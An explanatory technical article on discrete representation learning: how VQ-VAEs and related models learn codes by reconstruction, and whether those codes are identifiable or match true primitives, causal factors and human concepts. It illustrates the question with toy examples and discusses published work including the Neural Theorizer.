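# Whether discrete codes learned by reconstruction recover true primitives or match human concepts

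## How a model learns discrete codes by reconstruction, and what it would mean for them to be right

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image or a second of speech, into a much shorter description called the code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from the code. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the input and the approximation.

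In the simplest autoencoders, the code is a list of real numbers. Other designs use a discrete code, which is a symbol or string of symbols from a finite set. Discrete codes look a little like words or program instructions, and some researchers hope to read them that way. This resemblance doesn't establish what, if anything, the symbols correspond to outside the network. They might correspond to the operations that produced the data, to causes that someone could change, to ideas that a person would recognise, or to none of these.

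### From autoencoder to VQ-VAE

An autoencoder with unlimited room in its code could copy the input, so designers make the code small. In an example from Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, an encoder reduces an image of about three million numbers to about twelve thousand. If the encoder and decoder are both linear and the loss is the squared error, the best solution is equivalent to principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Deep networks extend the idea to patterns that don't fit a straight line or flat plane.

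The most popular discrete design is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) describes VQ-VAEs as the backbone of modern systems that turn images and audio into symbols. A VQ-VAE has a codebook, a learned list of vectors with one vector per symbol, and it processes an input x in three steps:

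1. The encoder turns x into a vector z of real numbers.
2. The model measures the distance from z to every vector in the codebook and takes the nearest, e. The position of e in the list is the discrete code.
3. The decoder receives e in place of z and produces the reconstruction x̂.

The lookup discards any difference between z and e. A working model repeats the lookup at many positions in the input. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into 32 by 32 grids of codes from a codebook of 512, which cut each image from 393,216 bits to 9,216. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

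The lookup makes training awkward because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. A small change in z usually doesn't change which codebook vector is nearest, so the lookup's derivative is zero. At the border between two codebook vectors, the result jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, named in Bengio, Léonard and Courville's *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). It uses the lookup in the forward pass but skips it in the backward pass, copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. The tutorial *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that this replaces one function's gradient with another's.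 *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

Since the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the reconstruction loss cannot train the codebook vectors, and they need a term of their own. With squared error as the reconstruction loss, the full training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences and sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The codebook loss, ‖sg[z] − e‖², pulls the selected codebook vector towards the encoder's output. The commitment loss, β‖z − sg[e]‖², pulls the encoder's output towards the selected vector, so that the outputs do not drift away faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set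 β to 0.25 and saw little difference between 0.1 and 2.0.

For a fixed set of encoder outputs, the codebook loss is smallest when each codebook vector sits at the average of the outputs that map to it. Mechanically, then, a code is the label of a cluster. (The word "variational" in the name is close to a formality: the extra term that regularises an ordinary variational autoencoder reduces here to a constant, which training can ignore.)

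### A worked example

Suppose the input is x = (1.0, 0.8) and the encoder, halfway through training, turns it into z = (0.9, 0.4). The codebook has three vectors. To keep the arithmetic short, let the decoder return whatever vector it receives.

| Code | Codebook vector | Squared distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 |

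Code 3 is nearest, so the decoder receives (1, 0) and returns (1, 0). The reconstruction loss is (1.0 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The codebook loss is 0.17, and the commitment loss is 0.25 × 0.17, or about 0.04.

The gradient of the reconstruction loss at the decoder's input is (0, −1.6), so increasing the second number would reduce the loss. The straight-through estimator copies this gradient onto z. The commitment loss adds (−0.05, 0.2), a weak pull back towards code 3, for a total of (−0.05, −1.4). If the update moves z against this total gradient with a step size of 0.2, z becomes (0.91, 0.68). The codebook loss, with the same step size, moves the vector for code 3 to (0.96, 0.16).

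On the next pass, the squared distance from z is about 0.11 to code 2 and 0.27 to code 3, so the input switches to code 2. The decoder now returns (1, 1), and the reconstruction loss falls from 0.64 to 0.04. The decoder's error alone caused the switch, and no part of the calculation depends on what code 2 might stand for.

### Why people hope to read the codes

An analyst can go through a codebook of 512 symbols one by one and look at the inputs that share each symbol, which isn't possible with a continuous code because it can take infinitely many values. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) uses this property to make a testable claim. Two video clips with the same symbol should resemble each other in whatever respect the codebook captures, and a statistical test can show if they don't.

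Van den Oord and colleagues argued that discrete codes may suit many kinds of data better than continuous ones, since language consists of discrete units, people write speech down as symbols, and reasoning often takes the form of rules such as "if it rains, I will use an umbrella". More recently, *Pitch Contour Tokenization using VQ-VAE and Its Application on Korean Traditional Music* (2026) treats the codes as interpretable units of musical analysis, whereas earlier audio work optimised codes for fidelity or bitrate. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) use codes as the instructions of small programs in their Neural Theorizer system, but they list as a limitation that meanings learned only through reconstruction need not match human concepts or true causal factors.

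Lu describes an extreme case in which a very powerful encoder numbers the items in the training data from 1 to N and the decoder looks each one up. Reconstruction is perfect, but the numbers carry no information about what the items have in common. Even a codebook of 512 entries has enough combinations for this, because a grid of 1,024 codes drawn from it can form 2^9,216 different strings, far more than any dataset has images.

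A less extreme worry is that the meaning of each symbol could depend on the symbols before it. Van den Oord and colleagues observe in a footnote that an encoder and decoder could use such dependence to compress the data further. Such a code is entangled, meaning that its symbols mix several primitives or change meaning with context. An analyst who looked up one symbol at a time would misread the code, even though the decoder could still reconstruct the data from it.

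### Primitives, causes and concepts

Even a symbol with a stable meaning could be right in one sense and wrong in another. It might match a primitive, one of the basic operations or factors that the data-generating process combines to produce everything else. It might match a causal factor, something an intervention could change without changing the rest. Or it might match a human concept, a distinction that people draw and name.

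A washing machine shows the difference between primitives, causal factors and human concepts. Suppose that a model learns codes from an electricity meter's record of several thousand washes. The primitives are the operations from which the machine's controller builds every wash: fill, heat, tumble, drain and spin. Temperature and spin speed are causal factors, because the owner can change each without the other by turning its dial. Draining is a primitive but hardly a separate causal factor, because the machine will not spin with a full drum. The owner describes the laundry with human concepts such as "delicates" and "cottons". "Delicates" combines cool water with a slow spin, so if a jumper comes out unharmed, the owner can't tell from the label which of the two protected it.

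If every household in the data used only the preset programmes, a decoder could reconstruct the meter's record from codes for the operations, for the dial settings or for the named programmes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about text in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, a method that learns from those changes will not isolate either one. The distinction is hard to see in many laboratory tests because the experimenter builds the data from operations that people can both name and apply one at a time.

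Total cholesterol is a familiar medical concept that turned out not to work as a cause of heart disease. Researchers once thought it was an important variable in the disease and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects, and a diet can raise it through either. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) would say that total cholesterol has no well-defined intervention, because raising the total doesn't specify which type should rise. Even if a code tracked the total perfectly and was easy to name, it would be a poor guide to treatment.

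Some real causes also have no matching concept that most people know. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a ripe apple. Most people don't understand the biological processes that ripen it, but almost everyone understands "redness", which on their account does not cause the apple's appearance. Vocabularies also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. One person may therefore understand a model's code when another cannot.

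To describe what a match with human concepts would require, Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a knob for each factor they understand and a display of the machine's representation. If turning the "colour" knob changes one element of the display, and turning the other knobs doesn't change that element, the person can name it "colour". They add that the change must be simple enough to follow. A code can therefore isolate a true factor without being understandable, since an element might respond to colour alone but shuffle the shades so thoroughly that nobody could tell which value meant which.

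### Renaming and identifiability

The numbers assigned to the codes are arbitrary. If we swapped the labels of codes 1 and 3 in the worked example without changing the vectors, the decoder would still receive (1, 0) and every loss would be the same. Three codes can be labelled in six ways, and 512 codes in 512 × 511 × … × 1 ways. It therefore makes sense to ask whether some code consistently means "left", but not to require that it be code 3.

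Researchers therefore define recovery as a match between the learned codes and the ground truth, up to a renaming of the symbols. The ground truth is the set of generating primitives or labels, which the experimenter knows and the model never sees. Continuous codes need a similar allowance. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal position, which a model could record from left to right or from right to left, with no reasonable way to decide between them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives an exact standard, which requires each learned coordinate to be a reversible function of one true variable but allows any order. A weaker standard requires only that groups of coordinates match groups of variables.

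Renaming the codes fixes only a mismatch in their names. It can't repair a code that moves an object left in some pictures and up in others, or one that means "left, then down" when the generator treats these as separate operations. Two codes that both mean "left" are a milder fault, and the definition of Marconato and colleagues allows such copies because a person can trace each of them back to the same factor. To find the right renaming, an experimenter runs labelled examples through the trained model and matches its codes to the labels. The experimenter uses these labels only to evaluate the codes, not to train the model.

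A good match in one trained model could be luck. Codes are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must have the same codes, apart from differences in naming. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs arrive at the same representation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also corresponds to something in the process that made the data. Even if a hundred runs on the washing-machine records all learned the named programmes, those programmes still wouldn't be the controller's operations.

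Low reconstruction loss does not show that a code recovers the true primitives or matches human concepts. Joshi and colleagues make this point about sparse autoencoders, a related method that describes each input with a few active features. A small error shows that the features are enough to rebuild the data, but other features might work as well. Proofs going back to 1999 show that unsupervised learning cannot, in general, recover the true factors without further assumptions. Under added assumptions, Nelson and colleagues prove that continuous codes nearly recover them, up to order and sign. Their proof requires that neither the decoder nor the true generator distorts distances much and that the true factors meet certain statistical conditions. Experimenters usually check recovery on synthetic data with known factors, but *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that one common correlation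 score can reach 0.97 even when the model has not identified those factors.

### What "only through reconstruction" leaves open

When a model learns its codes only through reconstruction, nobody supplies labels for what the codes should mean. The codes depend on the data, but also on the designers, who choose the size of the codebook, the number of codes per input and what else the decoder receives. In their speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues gave the decoder the speaker's identity alongside the codes. When they supplied a different speaker's identity, the same words came out in that speaker's voice. They reasonably took this as evidence that the codes left out the details of the voice, but encoding those details was largely unnecessary because the decoder already received the speaker's identity.

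Quirks of training also affect the learned codes. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes codebook collapse, a long-standing problem in which a model regularly uses only some of the available codes. Even when a model uses the whole codebook, its encoder outputs can lack variety. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* reports that WavTokenizer, an audio model, used all 4,096 of its codes while its encoder outputs varied in effectively 4 of 512 available dimensions.

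Many systems also add penalties to the basic loss. Baek and colleagues penalise long programs, as well as intermediate states that do not decode to valid observations. When they set the length penalty too high or removed the penalty on intermediate states, they lost most of the match between codes and primitives.

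## Two models that reconstruct perfectly and use different codes

Identifiability can fail in a world small enough to check by hand. Suppose the world contains a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. A generator makes each object by choosing a shape and a colour, so shape and colour are the primitives. An autoencoder stores each object as two bits. If every object has its own pair of bits, the decoder can rebuild all four without error.

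### Four objects and 24 codes

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the objects. In eight of them, one bit encodes shape and the other encodes colour. Shape can take either position, a circle can be 0 or 1, and red can be 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. These eight differ only in naming and order, so any of them would count as recovery.

The other 16 codes combine the primitives using XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. If circle and red are coded as 0, and square and blue as 1, the XOR of shape and colour is 0 for the red circle and the blue square, and 1 for the other two objects. Eight codes store shape and the XOR, and eight store colour and the XOR. The table gives one example of each.

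| Object | Shape, colour | Shape, XOR | Colour, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Blue circle | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| Red square | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| Blue square | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The code that stores shape and the XOR is entangled, because a 1 in its second bit means "blue" for a circle but "red" for a square. An analyst who collected the objects with a 1 in that position would find a blue circle and a red square, which share neither shape nor colour. Editing the code could also mislead the analyst, because flipping the second bit always changes only the colour, so it looks like a colour bit. But flipping the first bit changes both shape and colour.

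As the number of primitives grows, a smaller share of one-to-one codes give every primitive its own bit. Three two-valued primitives make eight objects, which have 40,320 one-to-one codes in three bits, and only 48 of those codes give every primitive its own bit.

### What an independence requirement adds

Reconstruction loss scores each object separately and ignores which properties tend to occur together. An independence requirement does use this information. Under it, knowing one bit of the code should not help anyone guess the other. The idea goes back to Barlow and colleagues in 1989. *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2018) recounts Barlow's view that a good representation of binary data should remove redundancy, which leads to bits that are as independent as possible. Barlow suggested no direct method for finding such codes, and the 2018 dissertation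 described the problem as still open.

Suppose the generator in the toy world chooses shape and colour by two separate fair coin flips. Each object then appears a quarter of the time, and so does each pair of bits, whichever of the 24 codes the model uses. The two bits are therefore independent in every code.

Now suppose that 80% of objects are red, and that half the objects of each colour are squares and half are circles. The XOR is 1 for red squares and blue circles, so it is 1 for half the objects of each colour. Colour therefore gives no information about the XOR, and the codes that store these two bits pass. The codes that store shape and the XOR fail, because the XOR is 1 for 20% of circles and 80% of squares.

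If, in addition, 70% of objects are circles, colour helps to predict the XOR, which is 1 for 30% of red objects and 70% of blue ones. Only the eight correct codes then pass.

| How the generator chooses | Shape, colour | Shape, XOR | Colour, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80% red, shape fair | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 80% red, 70% circles | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Yeredor (2010) proved the general rule in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*. If an observer sees independent binary sources only as XOR mixtures, the observer can work out the mixing, up to the order of the sources, if and only if none of the sources is a fair coin. The proof relies on entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is one bit for a fair coin and less for a biased one. The XOR of two independent biased bits is always less predictable than either bit. In the example with 80%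 red objects and 70% circles, colour has an entropy of 0.72 bits, shape 0.88 and the XOR 0.96. Colour and shape, the correct pair, therefore have the smallest total, at 1.60 bits, against 1.68 for colour and the XOR and 1.84 for shape and the XOR. A small sample could easily obscure the 0.08-bit difference between the two smallest totals.

For two bits, the theorem covers all 24 possible codes, because each uses only XOR, reordering and flipped bits. For three bits, only 1,344 of the 40,320 possible codes are of this kind.

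The requirement also works only if the primitives really are independent. Suppose that 70% of objects are circles, that 80% of the circles are red and that 80% of the squares are blue. Shape now helps to predict colour, so the correct code fails. The XOR is 0 for 80% of circles and 80% of squares, so it is independent of shape, and the only codes that pass are wrong ones that pair shape with the XOR. Balancing the dataset doesn't solve the problem, because showing every combination of shape and colour equally often recreates the two fair coins, and all 24 codes pass again.

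### Two codebooks inside one model

In the toy world, two models can use different codes for the same data. In *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, Hayashi (2026) studies a related problem in which two codebooks disagree within a single model.

The model is an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), which has no built-in codebook. Its encoder maps each input to a narrow probability distribution over a continuous latent space, and its decoder can turn any point in that space into an output. To generate new data, the model draws a point from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and decodes it.

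To get discrete codes from a VAE, researchers divide its latent space into labelled cells after training. They can label a point from the encoder's side, by finding which cluster of encoded data it belongs to, or from the decoder's side, by decoding it and finding which prototype output the result most resembles. Hayashi treats the encoder-side label as the code the model writes and the decoder-side label as the code it reads back. Agreement is the probability that the two labels match.

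Researchers usually look at a training report instead of checking agreement. The report includes the reconstruction error, the "rate" (how far each input's cloud departs from the prior), the frequency of each code, and the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the score VAEs are trained to maximise. Hayashi proved that for any number of codes greater than one, there are two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly and have identical reports, but agreement is 1 in one model and 0 in the other.

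The proof builds the two models explicitly. With three codes, it works as follows:

1. The latent space is a square with a uniform prior, cut into a grid of three rows and three columns. In both models, a point's row gives its written code and its column gives its read code.
2. The data consist of three items, A, B and C, which occur equally often.
3. The matched model encodes A in row 1, column 1, B in row 2, column 2, and C in row 3, column 3. Its decoder returns the right item from anywhere in that item's cell.
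4. The mismatched model encodes A in row 1, column 2, B in row 2, column 3, and C in row 3, column 1. Its decoder uses the same new positions.
5. In each model, the other six cells decode to six outputs that never occur in the data. Both models use the same six.

Each cell holds one ninth of the prior, so the rate is log 9, or about 2.20, for every item in both models. Since reconstruction is perfect, the ELBO is −2.20. The probability of generating A is also one ninth, and its logarithm is −2.20, so the ELBO equals the quantity it approximates and neither model has any inference error. Each row and each column contains one item, so each row number and each column number occurs a third of the time. Both models generate the same nine outputs with equal probability, so generated samples cannot be used to tell the models apart. The row and column numbers agree for all three items in the matched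 model and for none in the mismatched model.

These models are artificial. Two thirds of what they generate never occurs in the data, and Hayashi does not claim that training tends to produce such pairs. The mismatch is also only a renaming, which anyone could find and correct by tabulating written codes against read codes. It would not harm an analyst who is free to rename the symbols, but software that stores code 1 and must read back code 1 would fail every time.

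Renaming codes can't fix every mismatch. In an example from Hayashi, three codes occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. One table of written and read codes has an agreement of 0.917, while another has the same frequencies and mutual information but an agreement of 0. In the second table, written code 1 is read as either 2 or 3, and written codes 2 and 3 are both read as 1. Even the best renaming would make the codes match only 60% of the time. Hayashi proves this only for the tables, and it remains open whether two complete VAEs with such unequal code frequencies could have identical reports.

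### Agreement in trained models

Hayashi also measured agreement in five VAEs trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, using ten codes for each model. Agreement averaged 0.770 on encoded test images but fell to 0.525 when the models generated from the prior. Hayashi proves that such a drop is limited by how much the distribution of encoded data differs from the prior. If the two distributions were the same, agreement could not change.

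The figure of 0.770 depends on the labelling rules as well as the models. In 240 other trained VAEs, switching between four labelling rules changed agreement by a median of 0.565, with no change to the models. Agreement also depends on the choice of points. In an earlier paper, *Lost and Found in Translation*, Hayashi (2026) trained small VAEs on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Agreement averaged 0.994 at the centre of each input's cloud but 0.522 for points drawn from the whole cloud.

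A good training report therefore doesn't guarantee that a VAE's decoder reads the same codes that its encoder writes. High agreement between written and read codes also doesn't show that the codes are correct. Agreement is perfect even if both labelling rules give every point the same code, which carries no information. In the earlier paper, Hayashi uses the word "semantics" only for the match between written and read codes, not for meanings that a person would recognise. Items A, B and C have no parts, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to primitives.

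### A shared codebook can still mix primitives

A VQ-VAE avoids this kind of mismatch because its encoder and decoder share one codebook. Hayashi tested a single training run of a small VQ-VAE with ten codes on MNIST and found that the encoder's code matched the read code on all 10,000 test images. However, the test was easy to pass. The model used one code per image, so it could produce only ten different pictures. Hayashi found the read code by comparing each reconstruction with those ten pictures, so the test could fail only if the decoder produced nearly identical pictures for two codes.

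Sharing a codebook does not help separate shape from colour. Suppose a VQ-VAE for the toy world has two code positions, with two codebook vectors at each. The encoder can learn to output exactly the right vectors for any of the 24 codes. The reconstruction, codebook and commitment losses are then all zero, even if the code stores shape and the XOR. If the VQ-VAE instead has one position with four vectors, each object gets its own symbol, and the code has no separate parts for shape and colour.

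### Assumptions that make discrete codes unique

To rule out the mixed codes, researchers need an assumption about how the primitives affect the data. For continuous factors, independence alone is not enough, and *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) relies instead on sharp jumps in the density of the factors' values. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the values of a continuous latent variable often have no stable meaning, even when the model is identified as fully as theory allows. Some discrete models, by contrast, are unique except for the order of their variables, even if the data depend on those variables in a highly nonlinear way.

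*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) considers a generator that first chooses a combination of discrete states, such as "square" and "blue". It then draws a vector of real numbers from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for that combination. A function turns the vector into an observation, possibly with added noise. The vectors therefore follow a mixture of Gaussians, an assumption known as a mixture prior.

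The function must consist of linear pieces, as in a neural network with the common ReLU activation, and it must not fold the space of vectors too heavily. Kivva and colleagues illustrate the problem with the absolute value function, which folds the negative numbers onto the positive ones. Under this function, three equal clouds centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce exactly the same data as three centred at −2, 1 and 3.

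Under these assumptions, the data determine the distribution of the vectors up to an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift them. A rotation can mix two factors, so Kivva and colleagues add two conditions. Within each cloud, the coordinates must vary independently. Two of the clouds must also have variances whose ratio is different for every coordinate, which fixes the direction of the axes.

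To identify the discrete variables themselves, they also assume that no variable affects only coordinates that a single other variable also affects. Different states must affect the vectors differently, and the description must use as many hidden variables as the data allow. The data then determine the number of discrete variables, the number of states each has and how often each combination of states occurs, up to renaming.

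The toy world shows how the condition on coordinates excludes XOR. Suppose that shape affects only the first coordinate of the vector and colour affects only the second. If we describe the same data by shape and the XOR, we need both bits to work out the colour, so both affect the second coordinate. The XOR then affects only a coordinate that shape also affects, which breaks the condition. This argument works even if shape and colour are fair coins, when independence alone could not exclude any code. But it requires each primitive to affect at least one coordinate that the other does not.

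Kivva and colleagues simulated 50 small models, and the true parameters gave the single best fit to the data in every one. They also trained a VAE with a mixture prior on MNIST ten times. The correlation between the latent vectors from different runs was about 0.7 on a strict measure and above 0.9 on a looser one. These correlations measure how well the runs agree with each other, not whether they match whatever produced the digits. Kivva and colleagues also warn that their proofs apply to the likelihood, the exact probability that a model assigns to the data, whereas VAEs train on an approximation to it. They add that real data typically don't fit the assumed model.

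*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) replaces the continuous vector with one or more layers of hidden binary variables. Each layer generates the one below it, and the lowest generates the data. Lee and Gu fitted such a model to newsgroup posts, and it produced a general topic that they labelled "tech", with "graphics" and "space" beneath it.

Their main theorem relies on "pure children", variables that depend on only one variable in the layer above. If every hidden variable has at least three pure children, the model is unique up to the order of the variables in each layer. Two are enough if the remaining variables in the layer below can distinguish every combination of hidden states. In pictures of the four objects, colour could easily meet this requirement, since any pixel inside both outlines shows the colour whatever the shape. Shape meets it less easily, because a pixel near the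 corner of the square is filled only if the object is a square, but its value when filled also depends on the colour.

Lee and Gu prove a weaker result that doesn't require pure children. Each hidden variable must have at least three children, arranged in a suitable pattern, but those children can also depend on other hidden variables. The model is then unique for almost all parameter values. The exceptions almost never occur if the parameters are random, but people may choose the parameters deliberately, as the experimenter with the balanced dataset did in the toy world.

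Both results assume that the analyst already knows how many variables each layer contains. The layers must also shrink with depth. With three pure children for each hidden variable, a layer of 30 needs at least 90 variables below it. A convention fixes which state of each variable counts as 1, since the data alone cannot determine this.

Lee and Gu also show that, for an identifiable model, their estimates approach the true parameters as the sample grows, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. They estimate the parameters by maximising the likelihood with a penalty that favours few connections, not by minimising reconstruction loss. The likelihood can have a huge number of local peaks, so they designed a procedure for choosing the starting point. In simulations, the method performed well with up to 30 binary variables, or about a billion possible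 combinations, in the lowest hidden layer.

Conditions of this kind are hard to check on real data because analysts can't observe the hidden variables. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) raises this difficulty for a range of earlier results, including those based on mixture priors. It also proves that, in the models it studies, removing nearly all restrictions on the hidden variables' distribution makes exact identifiability fail for almost every parameter value. Estimates of both the parameters and the distribution can still approach the truth as the data grows.

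## Programs of hidden operations: the Neural Theorizer

A code can have separate parts if it is a sequence of steps, all carried out by the same network. Baek and colleagues built the Neural Theorizer on this idea. It receives only pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after, and represents each change as a short program whose instructions are symbols from a codebook. The experimenters chose the operations that produced the changes, so they can compare the learned codes with those operations.

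A pair might show an object in one cell of a grid and then in another. The model isn't given the number of operations between the two pictures, what those operations are, or which other pairs came from the same program. Many puzzle benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI, do group examples that share a rule. Baek and colleagues regard this grouping as a form of supervision, because it shows which differences between examples come from the rule and which come from the individual picture.

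### From a pair of pictures to a program

Suppose that an object has moved one cell down and one cell left. The Neural Theorizer processes the pair as follows:

1. The encoder turns the "before" picture x into a state s₁, which is a list of numbers. It encodes the "after" picture y in the same way.
2. A network called the theory programmer receives s₁ and the encoded y, and outputs a vector. The nearest codebook vector becomes the first instruction, as in a VQ-VAE.
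3. A second network, the executor, receives s₁ and the instruction, and computes a new state s₂.
4. The decoder turns s₂ into a picture, which the model compares with y.
5. The programmer receives s₂ and the encoded y, and chooses the next instruction. The loop continues up to a maximum number of steps, which is four during training on the grid.

If the model has learned the true primitives, its program here is "down, left" or "left, down". A symbol gets its meaning only from what the executor does when it receives that symbol, and the same executor runs every step of every program. The executor never receives y, so all information about the result has to pass through the chosen codes.

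Baek and colleagues pretrained the encoder and decoder on single observations, two million of them for the grid, so the system starts with a working representation of individual pictures and has to learn only how they change. The baselines start from the same encoder and decoder, so pretraining can't explain why their results differ from the system's.

### The preference for short programs

The model also needs a rule for deciding how many steps to keep. It decodes a picture after every step and selects the program length k that minimises

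λᵏ ℓ(y, ŷₖ)

where ŷₖ is the picture after k steps, ℓ is the reconstruction loss and λ is a constant. Training then improves the selected picture and ignores all later steps. If λ is greater than 1, each extra step multiplies the score by more than 1, so a longer program must earn its place with a lower loss.

In the down-left example, suppose that one code already produces roughly the right diagonal move, and that a second step would improve the picture slightly. The choice then depends on λ:

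| Program | Loss | Score, λ = 1.2 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Two steps | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.081 |

With λ = 1.2, the model keeps an extra step only if that step cuts the loss by more than a sixth. Here it keeps the one-step program, and training makes the diagonal code more accurate. With λ = 1 or 0.95, it keeps the two-step program.

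Baek and colleagues present this rule as applying the minimum description length principle and specify that λ is greater than 1, but their published settings don't always follow this. In the grid world, λ was 1 in the easiest version and 0.95 in the two harder ones, which slightly favours longer programs, so the good results there did not come from a penalty on long programs. λ fell from 1.01 to 0.99 during training on arithmetic and stayed between 1 and 1.05 for images.

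The rule also leaves out half of the minimum description length principle. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, the principle adds the length of the encoded model to the length of the data encoded with that model's help. *'Computing' as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* shows why both lengths matter. If the complete works of Shakespeare were a single entry in the codebook, one bit would be enough to encode them, but the codebook would be enormous.

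The Neural Theorizer's rule favors programs with fewer instructions, regardless of the size of the codebook. Adding a special code for "down-left" therefore carries no penalty and saves a step each time the code is useful. Penalizing codebook entries would weaken the incentive to add such codes but might not remove it. The grid world has 100,000 training pairs, and the benefit of a composite code that shortened thousands of programs could easily outweigh the penalty for adding it.

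### Grounding the intermediate states

Without a further constraint, only the final state of a program would have to decode to a sensible picture. The states along the way could be any lists of numbers that happened to help later steps. To prevent this, Baek and colleagues add a state-grounding loss:

L = Σₖ ‖sₖ − sg[E(D(sₖ))]‖²

Here D is the decoder, E is the encoder and sg is the stop-gradient from the VQ-VAE loss. The model decodes each state into a picture, encodes that picture again and measures how far the result is from the original state. On a grid of 100 cells with one object, only 100 pictures are valid, so the loss pushes every intermediate state towards one of 100 encoded positions.

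Grounding excludes a code that leaves the object in a halfway state that can't be drawn, but it allows a code for "down-left" because that code takes one valid picture directly to another.

### Three worlds with known primitives

Baek and colleagues tested the system in three worlds:

| World | Primitives | Steps in training | Most steps in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Move one cell up, down, left or right | 1–3 | 8 |
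| Arithmetic | Multiply by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 1–3 | 6 |
| Image editing | Eight edits to small photographs | 1–2 | 4 |

The eight edits raise or lower an image's brightness, shift its hue in either direction, flip it horizontally or vertically, rotate it by 90 degrees, or cover its top-left quarter with a grey square.

In each world, the experimenters varied how many of the short programs appeared in training. The hardest setting included about a third of them, plus a few that were always present. On the grid, one to three moves can take an object to 24 different positions relative to its start, if we leave out moves that cancel. The hardest split trains on 11 of these displacements:

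- up
- down-down, left-up, down-left and down-right
- up, down, left or right three times in a row
- down-down-left and down-right-right

Only "up" appears alone in the data. A learner has to work out the other three moves from combinations. Removing "up" from "left-up" gives "left", removing "left" from "down-left" gives "down", and removing "down" from "down-right" gives "right".

But reconstruction and grounding don't uniquely determine the codes in this world. A codebook with the six codes up, left, right, down-two, down-left and down-right can reproduce all 11 training displacements, even though it has no code for "down". For three cells down, the program is "down-two, up, down-two", which never leaves the board if the original movement didn't. Every intermediate state is a valid picture. The 11 programs take 22 steps in total, compared with 27 if they use only the true primitives. A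 preference for short programs would therefore select the wrong codebook, even with only six codes available. With λ above 1, the true primitives aren't the best solution.

### Three ways to check the codes

Baek and colleagues begin with a code–primitive table. They apply every learned code to a set of test inputs and count how often the result matches the effect of each true primitive. The entry for code i and primitive j is

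Cᵢⱼ = Σₙ 1[code i applied to xₙ gives the result of primitive j]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the grid and in arithmetic, a match must be exact. If the model has recovered the primitives, each code it uses has all its counts under one primitive, and every primitive has at least one code.

They also calculate a score called primitiveness. They apply each true primitive to a set of inputs and check whether any single code would have given the same result:

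Primitiveness = (1/N) Σₙ maxₐ 1[code a applied to xₙ gives yₙ]

The sum runs over N pairs (xₙ, yₙ), each produced by one primitive. A score of 1 means, for every pair, some code could reproduce the change. In the hardest grid split, a model that only memorised the training displacements would score 0.25, because "up" is the only primitive among them. The six-code alternative above would score 0.75.

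The transfer test uses two pairs made by the same hidden program. The model infers a program from the first pair, (x₁, y₁), and the experimenters then run that program, unchanged, on x₂:

ŷ₂ = D(program(E(x₂)))

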